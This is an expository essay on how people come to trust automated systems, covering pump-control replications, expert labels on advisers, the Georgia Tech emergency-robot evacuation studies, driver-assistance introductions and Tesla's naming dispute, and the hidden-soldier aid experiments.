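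Dependability ranked first in seven of the eight rows, and faith never ranked first at the start. Jieun Lee suggests that people have changed since the 1980s, when Muir and Moray collected their data and automation was unfamiliar. Muir and Moray's operators left the pump to the controller only 12% of the time, compared with 64% in the first replication.

Another explanation for the agreement is that the two questions were nearly the same. The one about dependability was "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" and the one about overall trust was "To what extent do you trust the pump?" The agreement is therefore weak evidence of where the trust came from.

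The samples are also too small to establish an order. In the second replication, faith accounted for 72% of the variation after the last training session and 13% at the next measurement. The students' reasons for trusting a pump probably did not change that much in between. Muir and Moray had even fewer operators, so their sequence could easily be due to chance too.

Another item on the questionnaire, which Muir called responsibility, comes closer to purpose. It asked how far the pump performed "the task it was designed to do". Muir and Moray had found that competence, or how well the pump did its work, was the better predictor of overall trust. In the replications, responsibility was the better predictor in eight of the nine pump conditions the first time and seven of nine the second. But the two ratings were correlated in the first replication (0.64 to 0.97), so small differences could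 determine which predicted trust better. The students also gave their ratings after training, when they already knew the pump.

Lee and See's more modest point, that people build trust from whatever information they have, still holds. Neither Muir's order nor its reverse seems to hold in every case. To find out how much a statement of purpose adds to trust, researchers have to give it to only some people, or vary its content, and ask about trust before anyone has used the system.

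### The same advice from a novice and an expert

Poornima Madhavan took this approach in a 2005 doctoral thesis on how operators use decision support systems, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability*. "Pedigree" here means the expertise that a description attributes to an adviser. In 2007 Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann, who had supervised the thesis, published two experiments on the subject in the journal *Human Factors*.

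In the first, people read descriptions of advisers and rated them without receiving any advice. Each adviser was described as a person or an automated system, and as a novice or an expert. These ratings measured initial trust in the strict sense, which the pump experiments did not.

People expected the automated adviser to be more reliable than the human one, whether the two were described as novices or experts. But they trusted the automated adviser more only when the two were described as novices. When the two were described as experts, they trusted the human more.

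So people thought the automated expert was more reliable than the human expert but trusted it less. The label seems to lead people to assume competence, much as described above, but assumed competence does not translate directly into trust. Perhaps "expert" suggests judgement and responsibility when used of a person, but only a large store of knowledge when used of a program. This is a guess, but it fits the idea that a label's meaning depends on the category it refers to.

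In the second experiment, people screened images of luggage with the help of these advisers, who were right either 90% or 70% of the time. People accepted more advice from the automated novice than from the human novice. But when the advisers were right only 70% of the time, use of the automated expert fell relative to use of the human expert. A flattering label may therefore raise reliance on a system at first but make it fall more when the system errs, because the errors contradict what the label led people to expect.

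An earlier experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, described by Lee and See, varied only whether participants believed their helper was human. Participants ran a pasteurising plant and could hand the pump over to an automatic controller or to what they took to be another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust fell quickly in both groups when the pump began to perform badly, but it was more closely related to the decision to delegate when people believed the helper was a machine. When they believed it was a person, delegation also depended on how trustworthy they thought they seemed to others, and those who thought they seemed less trustworthy delegated more.

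The researchers explain this by suggesting that people feel fully responsible for what an automatic controller does but feel they share responsibility with a colleague. If this is right, describing a program as if it were a colleague could change how people use it, even if they expect the same performance.

### Better ratings and actual reliance

A label that improves people's ratings of a system does not necessarily make them rely on it more. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said on questionnaires that they preferred automated aids to human ones, but were more likely to neglect the automated aids when they had the chance to use them.

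Trust and reliance were only loosely connected in the two pump replications. Average trust was almost identical, at about 80 out of 100, but students left the pump to the automatic controller 64% of the time in the first replication and only 27% in the second. Students who trusted the pump more tended to use the controller more in the first replication, but the correlation was modest (0.31), and it was close to zero in the second (0.09). Muir and Moray had reported a high correlation.

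One reason may be that people do not use a controller in proportion to their trust. In the first replication, three students ran the pump entirely by hand and three left it entirely to the controller. Lee and See's loop between trust and reliance would produce such a split, because only people who try the automation see it work. Even a slight influence from a label could then make a large, lasting difference to a few people and none to the rest, while barely changing the group's average trust.

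Jieun Lee also asked the students in the second replication how confident they were in running the pump themselves. When a student's trust exceeded that confidence, the controller ran the pump 31% of the time, compared with 25% when confidence exceeded trust. Lee and Moray's trade-off predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small.

An experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, reported by Lee and See, gives direct evidence that hearsay can change behaviour. People normally respond more slowly to an alarm after it has given false warnings. Gossip suggesting that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this slowing. The gossip was about the alarm's accuracy, not its purpose, so people did not have to infer the alarm's competence from its category. Still, a false statement about the system changed what people did even though their own experience of the alarm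 contradicted it.

A label's most important effect on automation bias would be on how much people check the system. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. If a label raises trust, and trust reduces monitoring, then a label should lead people to miss more errors. Both steps have some support, but the evidence for the second is a correlation. Operators who were busy with the heater may have watched the pump less, and trusted it more because they saw fewer of its faults. The television viewers and the readers of Madhavan and Wiegmann's descriptions had no errors to catch. The luggage screeners did, but agreeing with an adviser more often is not in itself bias. To test whether labels increase automation bias, an experiment would have to count how often people follow wrong advice under each label.

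### When a stated purpose is good evidence

Users have reason to consider a system's stated purpose, because it is evidence of competence to the extent that makers of good systems are more likely to state it than makers of bad ones.

Suppose half of the programs on the market read heart traces well and half read them badly. Ninety per cent of the good ones carry the label "specialist in heart traces". If false labels are costly, perhaps because regulators fine the makers, only 30% of the bad ones carry it too. The chance that a labelled program is good is then

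(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 75%.

If makers lose nothing by using false labels, makers of bad programs will use the label as often as makers of good ones. The probability that a labelled program is good is then 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 50%, which is what the user would have believed without the label.

The title "engineer" is informative because examiners and regulators vouch for it. People who respond the same way to the sign on the television are taking a rule that works well in most of their dealings with professionals and applying it to a label that nobody vouched for.

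The European Union's AI Act (2024) tries to supply that basis for AI systems. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as set out in the instructions, technical documentation, and sales materials and statements. Unlike the sign on a television, this stated purpose brings legal duties for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and medicine. Their providers must manage the risks that arise when people use the system for that purpose, and must state its accuracy in the instructions.

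The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even after an honest explanation of what a program is for, a hurried doctor may remember that it reads heart traces and forget that it is meant only for adult patients. The explanation also doesn't identify which readings are wrong, so someone still has to check them.

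Article 14, which covers that oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. In Skitka's training experiment, awareness reduced commission errors but did not eliminate them.

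## The emergency guide robot: trust that survives a visible failure

In most of the label experiments, people formed an opinion of a system before it had done anything wrong. But in an evacuation experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, half of the participants first watched a robot labelled as an emergency guide lose its way. Minutes later, they had to decide whether to follow it out of a smoky building. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all of them followed it.

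### The walk, the smoke and the two exits

The volunteers, mostly college students, expected to follow a robot to a conference room, read an article and answer questions about it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), the researchers also told them the study was testing how well the robot could guide people to a room. The robot had an unlit sign on its side reading "Emergency Guide Robot", and a hidden researcher steered it.

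Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot led some participants straight to a conference room and took others into the wrong room first, where it drove in a circle twice. Once the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had originally come in through was in another direction and had exit signs.

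Thirty people began the main study, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). Two never left the conference room, and the researchers excluded two more. The remaining 26 all followed the robot, 13 after good guidance and 13 after bad. Both groups were small, but the 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 13 is 75% to 100%, so it is unlikely that many people in this situation would have refused.

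Following the robot may not have been a mistake. The exit at the back was real, so nobody in the main study made a commission error in the strict sense. Participants also had some reason to try another way out, because the smoke was in the hallway they had come through. Still, they followed the robot instead of using a marked exit they had used before, even though the robot had just got lost while guiding half of them.

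The follow-up conditions, with 16 people in all, came closer to testing wrong advice. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main study followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 in the follow-ups must have followed it, while two waited and three left.

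Most of the people the robot directed to the dark room did not go back the way they had come. That count includes anyone who stood waiting for further instructions, so it doesn't show that most of them entered the room. The researchers found that only errors during the emergency itself stopped anyone from following the robot.

### What the participants said

Some participants said they had followed the robot because of its sign, according to Engadget. The article does not say how many, so the evidence that the robot's stated purpose influenced them is anecdotal. Still, in a passage quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, the researchers call it concerning that participants seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" after seeing it make mistakes in a related task.

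*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) gives a fuller account of the answers. Most participants had noticed the robot's early mistake. Several explained away the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Many had looked almost entirely at the robot and had not noticed the exit sign.

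When asked whether they trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they did. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their answer from what they had just done. Ratings that Skitka and Goddard collected after the task have the same weakness, but here it is visible in the participants' own wording.

### The same failure on a screen

The result surprised the researchers because their earlier participants had behaved quite differently in simulations. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two experiments in which online workers had to find the exit of a virtual maze twice, each time with the option of a robot guide. In the first experiment, 106 people played for a bonus of up to a dollar. In the second, 129 people had to act as if in a real emergency and "survived" only if they got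 out in time. In the first round of both experiments, some robots took a long detour or stopped where there was no exit.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, used a simulation much closer to the later physical experiment. A virtual robot labeled as an emergency guide led people to a meeting room, either directly or by looping through another room. They then got a message that a fire alarm was sounding and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a clearly visible sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

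| Experiment | Followed after good guidance | Followed after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Online maze, bonus at stake | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Online maze, emergency | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Virtual office, emergency | 40 of 56 (71%) | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Real building, main study | 13 of 13 (100%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |

The maze figures cover only people who had chosen the robot in the first round. Following the robot is also a poor measure of trust. Of the 42 people who stayed with a failed robot when a bonus was at stake, 20 did not say they trusted it, and 12 of those 20 were simply curious.

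### Poor at one task but built for another

Someone who trusts the robot because its purpose is to guide people in emergencies can accept that it got lost and still follow it. To them, failing to lead a visitor to a meeting is weak evidence about how the robot will perform in a fire, because leading visitors to meetings isn't its purpose.

How weak depends on how much the two tasks have in common. Suppose a participant thinks it 80% likely that the robot is a competent evacuation guide, and believes that competent guides get lost on ordinary errands 20% of the time and incompetent ones 40% of the time. After watching the robot get lost, the participant should put the chance that it is competent at

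(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 = 67%.

If the robot instead gets lost in a fire drill, which competent guides do 5% of the time and incompetent ones 80% of the time, the same calculation gives a 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 20% chance that it is competent. So a person can reasonably discount a failure at an unrelated task, and Lee and See would consider trusting some functions of a system more than others good calibration.

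Finding a meeting room and finding an exit are closely related tasks, because each requires information about the building's layout and the robot's position in it. Participants could have supposed that the designers had tested the evacuation routes with special care, but nobody had told them so.

A participant with 67% confidence in the robot would still have little reason to ignore an exit sign unless they also believed that the robot knew something the sign could not show, such as where the fire was. It is sensible to expect this of a good emergency guide, and it may be the most important belief that the label encouraged. Wagner commented that people seem to think such robots know more about the world than the robots really do.

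The 2015 simulation counts against purpose as the whole explanation. That robot also carried emergency signs and failed at an errand rather than an evacuation, yet three quarters of the people who had seen it fail refused to follow it. In the maze, the robot failed at the same task it would perform next, so the purpose explanation predicts a fall in use. None of these experiments compared a labelled robot with an otherwise identical unlabelled one, so the label's effect remains unknown.

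### Other reasons to follow

Participants may have thought the building was safe because they were in an experiment. Several said so, and if they felt no risk, following the robot was not trust in Lee and See's sense, which requires some vulnerability. However, the online workers were in no danger either, and they still abandoned the faulty robot. One difference is that the workers could lose the game, while a student who felt safe in the real building lost nothing by following the robot.

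Participants may also have been deferring to the experimenters, who had asked them to follow the robot and had not withdrawn the request when the alarm sounded. The researchers suggested that some people followed it out of politeness or because they thought they had to in order to finish the study. In the breakdown condition, some participants followed the robot even after an experimenter gave them a reason to doubt it, though they may have assumed that someone had since repaired it.

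A study described by Wagner and colleagues suggests that people also comply with robots when they don't know they are in an experiment. A robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals did about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Fifteen people recognised it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them still let it in. Holding a door for a robot is a smaller favour than following one through smoke, but an experimenter's instructions can't explain why people did it.

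Wagner and colleagues cite research that people in emergencies become passive and accept most directions. *The Development of Overtrust*, an analysis by other researchers, suggests that people in danger may shift responsibility onto the robot. In the first round of the maze experiments, however, before anyone had seen the robot perform, 85% chose it when a bonus was at stake but only 70% chose it in the emergency. Some of those who refused wrote that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. But these participants only imagined the fire, which is a poor substitute for being in a building with smoke. In the real building, everyone followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic, so comparing the two groups cannot show why they followed.

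Attention seems to me the best-supported explanation. In the 2015 simulation, the instructions told participants that they could take any path and that their choice would not affect their pay, and an exit sign was in plain view. Across all versions of that experiment, 126 of the 149 people who did not follow the robot went to the nearby marked exit. In the real building, nobody told participants they had a choice, and many never saw the sign. Wagner and colleagues concede that these people may not have been deciding whether to trust the robot. They still failed to check its guidance, which is enough for automation bias, but if they never compared following the robot with an alternative, they had no need to discount its earlier failure.

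The robot's physical presence may have added to this. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video.

### Later evacuations

A more recent simulation, reported by Wagner (2021) in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, fits the attention explanation. In it, 75% of people followed a robot that offered to lead them all the way to an exit if it had made no mistake, and 60% did if it had made one. When a crowd was running the other way, those shares fell to 45% and under 12%.

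If the two effects simply added up, the last figure would be about 30%. The earlier mistake therefore mattered much more when participants could see other people choosing another route. The 26 people at Georgia Tech had no crowd drawing their attention to a different exit.

What a robot says can also offset what people have seen. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if it explained itself. In the 2015 simulation, a robot that had taken the roundabout route won back most of its followers if, during the emergency, it apologised, promised to do better or displayed "This exit is closer". The exit was not noticeably closer, and nobody tried to check. An apology or promise made straight after the mistake had no significant effect.

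The size of this recovery is uncertain because the researchers excluded people who could not recall the robot's message, and no one in the groups without a message was excluded this way. But timing may have played a part. The physical robot's sign was unlit during the walk and lit up when the alarm sounded, so it may have reminded people of the robot's purpose just as they had to choose.

The study closest to a physical replication is *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 114 people for evacuation experiments at Pennsylvania State University and analysed one condition with 14 of them, aged 20 to 65. A robot led each person to a room, smoke alarms went off four minutes after the person sat down, and the robot then headed for an unfamiliar exit further away than the one the person had come in by. Twelve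 of the 14 followed it. This supports the finding that people will follow a robot past a marked exit, and extends it beyond students. However, the robot did not fail during the experiment, so the result does not show whether people's trust would have survived a mistake.

Making people less willing to follow robots would also do harm, because people can be slow to evacuate. Wagner notes that some people were still at their desks six hours after the 1993 World Trade Center evacuation began, and recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures to get people moving. A robot that does this well will also be harder to disobey when it points people to a dark room.

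## Driver assistance: what people are told before the first drive

Driving researchers have come closer than the Georgia Tech robot team to isolating the effect of how a system is introduced. They put several groups in the same simulated car, tell each group something different about it, and record where the drivers look and how they react when the automation reaches its limits.

The systems in these studies leave different amounts of work to the driver. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers and watches the road. Conditional automation, which engineers call Level 3, does all the driving on suitable roads, and the driver may look away until an alarm signals them to take over. A driver who reads a message on the motorway is therefore misusing adaptive cruise control, but may be using conditional automation as intended if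 they can still respond to the alarm in time.

### Two introductions to the same car

In *Introduction matters* (2018), Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler gave each of 40 people one of two introductions to a conditionally automated car in a simulator, one designed to raise trust and the other to lower it. Each introduction consisted of a video, a text and a practice drive of about two minutes, according to *Driver Research*, an article by the simulator manufacturer FAAC.

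| | Trust-raising introduction | Trust-lowering introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Video | How automated driving works, including the sensors | The same, plus a scene in which the occupant takes over, with no danger involved |
| Text | Having to take over is possible but unlikely | Having to take over is possible at any time |
| Practice drive | Take-over alarm on an empty road | Take-over alarm at short notice, with a broken-down vehicle ahead |

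Everyone then drove for 17 minutes on a simulated highway, with a side task to do. In the second of three situations, they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle. In the other two, taking over was optional.

The trust-raising introduction led to higher trust ratings, a medium-sized difference by the usual statistical convention. People who received it also looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the side task. In the emergency they took an average of 1.15 seconds longer to take control, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels about 38 metres. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* puts their crash rate at 30%, which implies 20 people per group.

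If the introductions had made no difference, all six crashes would have fallen in the same group only about 2% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain, because six crashes among 20 people are compatible with a true crash rate from 12% to 54%.

Accounts of the two harmless situations conflict. Realtime Technologies reports that the trust-lowering group voluntarily took control 2.5 times as often, usually by tapping the brakes. In the researchers' abstract, the odds of overruling the system are instead 3.65 to 5 times higher in the trust-raising group. The abstract may have swapped the groups, since the trust-lowering group watched the road more and so would more plausibly have intervened more. This discrepancy does not affect the results for the emergency or for where people looked.

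However, the practice drive makes the emergency results harder to interpret. Both groups practised taking over, but only the trust-lowering group practised avoiding an obstacle, which the emergency later required. That group may have reacted faster because of this rehearsal, regardless of how much they trusted the car. A near-crash in practice also gives drivers direct experience of the system, which is different from being told about it. The experiment shows that a few minutes of preparation can change how much people monitor a car, but not how much the words alone contributed.

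The crashes look more like the result of complacency than omission errors in the usual sense, since the alarm did sound. These drivers had left so much to the car that they needed more time to take back control. Across the experiment, people who reported more trust watched the road less. We would expect this if the introduction affected monitoring through trust, but, as is usual with statistical mediation, the correlation doesn't establish that trust was the cause.

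### Cruise control over three drives

A single 17-minute drive can't show whether the effect of an introduction lasts. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems published an experiment in 2013 that followed drivers for six weeks. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment and a later study on real roads.

The researchers selected 51 people from 396 applicants and formed three matched groups of 17. Each group read a different description of an adaptive cruise control. The correct description covered the situations in which the sensors would fail and the driver would have to step in. The idealised description left those situations out, and the over-critical one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times with an identical system. They also worked continuously on a visual side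 task while driving, and the researchers took slower work on it as a sign that the driver was expecting trouble.

| Description | Trust over the three drives | Side task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers eased off before difficult situations |
| Idealised | Started slightly higher, then fell steadily | Drivers eased off only once they had met the problem |
| Over-critical | Started lower, then rose steadily | Caution about the invented problems faded by the second drive |

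Drivers given the idealised description therefore trusted the system slightly more on the first drive, but they lost that extra trust afterwards. The correctly informed drivers met the same failures, but their trust kept growing.

The reason is probably that drivers interpret a failure differently when they expect it. A driver who has read that the cruise control can stop detecting the vehicle ahead on a sharp bend is ready to brake when this happens, and the system has behaved as described. A driver who has read nothing about bends has to brake in a hurry, and learns that the system is worse than it seemed and that the description was incomplete. That gives the driver a reason to wonder what else the description left out.

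Surprise cannot fully explain the fall in trust, however. By the second drive, the people given the idealised description were doing less of the side task as difficult situations approached, so they evidently expected them. If surprise alone lowered trust, trust should have levelled off by then, but it kept falling. The thesis proposes that the more mental effort people spend correcting a wrong picture of the system, the more trust they lose. Lasting suspicion of the description would have the same effect.

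Trust sometimes recovers after a failure. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had people make three simulated drives with conditional automation and introduced a failure early or late in the third. Trust dropped immediately, then returned to its earlier level. One difference is that this automation went back to working properly, whereas the cruise control kept failing in the same situations for six weeks.

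### Limits that drivers never meet

Problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to drop out of their mental model of the cruise control. This made the over-critical group's model more accurate, because the researchers had invented those problems. But a driver who never encounters a problem cannot tell whether it is invented or just rare.

In the road study, fifteen people with no experience of cruise control read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove a real car on the same route ten times in two months. Their trust followed the power law of learning, in which each repetition adds less than the one before. It levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel, and did not decline. Here too, the drivers tended to forget limits they did not encounter, even though they had read about them in the manual for the car they were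 driving. A few weeks after buying a car, an owner may therefore trust it firmly but have half forgotten the situation most likely to cause a crash.

The thesis recommends that cars display periodic reminders of their limits. This seems sensible, but drivers would probably ignore frequent reminders, as doctors ignore most drug alerts.

### Trust or knowledge

The correctly informed drivers trusted the cruise control more over time and still turned their attention to the road at the right moments. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had functional specificity.

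This may explain why a warning helped here when it did little for the Australian medical students. The students' warning gave them no reason to check one alert rather than another, whereas the drivers knew which situations to look out for. People soon tire of checking everything and stop, but looking up before a bend takes little effort.

In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' understanding of adaptive cruise control affected how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. An introduction may therefore change behaviour mainly through what people know about a system, with trust playing a smaller part.

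Evidence from a more capable car points the other way. In a test-track experiment, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour, until the vehicle in front pulled aside to reveal a stationary object in their path. Only drivers with high trust crashed, some of them without touching the steering wheel. However, the drivers who trusted the car most may also have been those who believed it could detect and avoid such an object. They could have crashed as much because they misunderstood what the car could do as because they trusted it too much, and comparing high-trust with low-trust drivers can't separate the two explanations.

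### What a name seems to permit

Few buyers get an introduction as careful as the ones in these experiments, but all of them see the product's name. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, all of which required constant supervision. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", Tesla's system, compared with 33% or lower for each of the other four names, including "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist". Six per cent thought napping would be safe with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others.

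The answers were generally optimistic, and they were also wrong about what each system allowed. General Motors designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving on certain highways, while Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The word "Autopilot" may not explain the whole difference, though, because Tesla's system was by far the most famous of the five and many people would have seen news reports or videos about it.

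### The California case

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, took Tesla to an administrative court over the names of its driver-assistance features. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had marketed its cars since May 2021 with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also advertised a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then, and the DMV said in 2025 that they still could not.

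After a five-day hearing in July 2025, Judge Juliet Cox concluded that the names were misleading and violated state law. According to Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, she found that "Autopilot" belonged to a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", but did not find the word "unambiguously false". The evidence included surveys that asked people who had seen Tesla's claims whether they thought the car could drive itself.

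Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla avoided suspension by no longer using the name in its Californian marketing, the DMV announced in February 2026 (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

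Tesla nevertheless sued the DMV that month to overturn the decision, and the suit appears to be still pending. In the filing, quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), Tesla argues that nobody was misled because no one could buy or use either system without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". It adds that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor. Tesla's lawyer had similarly said at the hearing that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained the need for supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

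The argument has some force, because most survey respondents have never bought the car or read its warnings, so their answers may exaggerate what owners believe. But a general statement that a car is not autonomous is closer to the warning the medical students read than to the correct description of the cruise control. Owners may accept that they are responsible for supervising the car and still not know which situations it handles badly. They may also remember the name longer than the warnings, since they see and use it far more often.

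In a separate case, Californian buyers accuse Tesla of falsely claiming that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and so persuading them to pay extra for software that does not work. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed thousands of them to sue as a group. The judges held that the buyers could not show that all of them had been exposed to the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the claim was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have since asked the full court to consider whether they can sue as a group. Experimenters avoid the problem of uneven exposure by giving everyone in a group the same text.

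### From belief to behaviour

This evidence doesn't establish how the names affected what drivers did. The DMV had to show that Tesla's marketing was misleading, which is a question about belief. People may tell a survey that hands-free driving is safe but never try it, or do it on a long, empty road despite knowing it is unsafe. The simulator experiments do show behaviour changing, but in response to detailed descriptions or a rehearsed emergency, which give people far more information than a name does.

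In the cruise control results, drivers' beliefs moved towards the truth as they gained experience, whatever they had read at the start. This suggests that a misleading name should have its largest effect on the first few drives, and after that in rare situations the driver has not yet met. In those situations the driver can judge only by the name, the warnings and a long run of uneventful driving, which supports what the name implies.

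In October 2026 Tesla began using the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" for its system on its European websites, while keeping "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American site, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). If drivers in the two places differ in how closely they watch the road, the name may not be the reason, because the version that Dutch regulators approved in April is also more restrictive than the American one.

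## The hidden-soldier task: how errors undo high initial trust

In the cruise control experiments, experience made drivers' beliefs more accurate. Psychologists at Cameron University in Oklahoma found that experience can also turn too much trust into too little. Their students at first expected a computer aid to spot hidden soldiers almost without fail. After seeing its answers, most refused to rely on it, even when they knew it had made far fewer mistakes than they had.

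### Two hundred photographs

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, describes the task. Students looked at about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second, and about half contained one soldier, sometimes easy to see and sometimes well camouflaged. The students then had as long as they liked to say whether a soldier was there. The researchers told them that a program would scan each photograph for contrasts that suggested a person. The program displayed either the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

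In one version, published as *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students did the task with or without the aid. Those who had it saw its answer before giving their own, and knew that its accuracy was about 90%, 75% or 60%. They made errors 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. The researchers concluded that misuse (over-reliance) was more common than disuse (under-reliance).

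This is true of the rates but not necessarily of the number of mistakes. Suppose the two rates apply to an aid that is right on 180 of 200 slides. A student would make about 5 mistakes by following it when it is wrong (27% of 20) and about 23 by rejecting it when it is right (13% of 180). With an aid that is right on only 120 slides, the figures would be about 22 and 16. These numbers are rough because the researchers derived the rates from a signal-detection model instead of counting errors. But they show that students with the best aid would have gained more from trusting it further than from doubting it.

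The students did not rely more on the more reliable aids, which is harder to justify. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, cites research suggesting that an aid may do more harm than good once its reliability falls below about 70 to 75%. Students with the 60% aid therefore had good reason to ignore it. Dzindolet's group suspected that the students might have adjusted better with feedback after every slide, since they had learned the reliability figure only near the start.

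### Fifty cents a slide

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) compares the automated aid with a human one in three experiments with nearly 275 students. The Army report gives details of what appear to be the same experiments.

Some students learned that they would see the program's answers, and others that they would see the previous participant's. The instructions said that neither aid was perfect. Before seeing any answers, students predicted that in 200 slides the program would make about 14 errors (93% correct) and the person about 46 (77% correct).

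In other conditions, students saw the program's answer only after giving their own and rating their confidence in it. After the last slide, the researchers told some students how many errors they and the program had each made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the program's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Among those who knew that the program had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers.

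Choosing their own answers over the program's cost students little, even though the choice looks irrational. If a student is wrong on 20% of slides and the program on 10%, the student loses an average of one correct answer in ten, or 50 cents in coupons.

Distrust was only one of the reasons students wrote down for not relying on the aid. In one experiment, 23% of participants wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt that they ought to be paid for their own work; 44% gave this reason when the aid was human, but only 17% when it was automated. This difference makes it more striking that students neglected automated aids more than human ones, despite rating the automated aids more favourably.

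The same researchers found mainly over-reliance in one set of experiments and mainly under-reliance in another. They attribute the difference to timing, because people are tempted to use an answer as a shortcut when it is already on the screen, but not when it arrives after they have decided. This is plausible, but the measure of reliance also changed. A student could sensibly follow an aid on a single slide but refuse to stake all ten payments on it.

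I suspect that people who answer first also under-rely on the program because its errors are easier for them to notice than their own. A student who has clearly spotted a soldier and then reads "absent" knows that the program is wrong, but a student who misses a soldier usually doesn't know it. In a follow-up experiment, telling students about the program's superior performance, either after each slide or at the end, reduced their under-reliance, which is consistent with this explanation.

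### An excuse that fits good and bad aids alike

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, used the soldier task in three more studies to track how trust in the aid changed. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. They trusted and relied on the aid more if the researchers had explained why it might err.

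The explanation had this effect even when the trust was unwarranted, so it led people to rely on poor aids as well as correcting unfair judgements of good ones.

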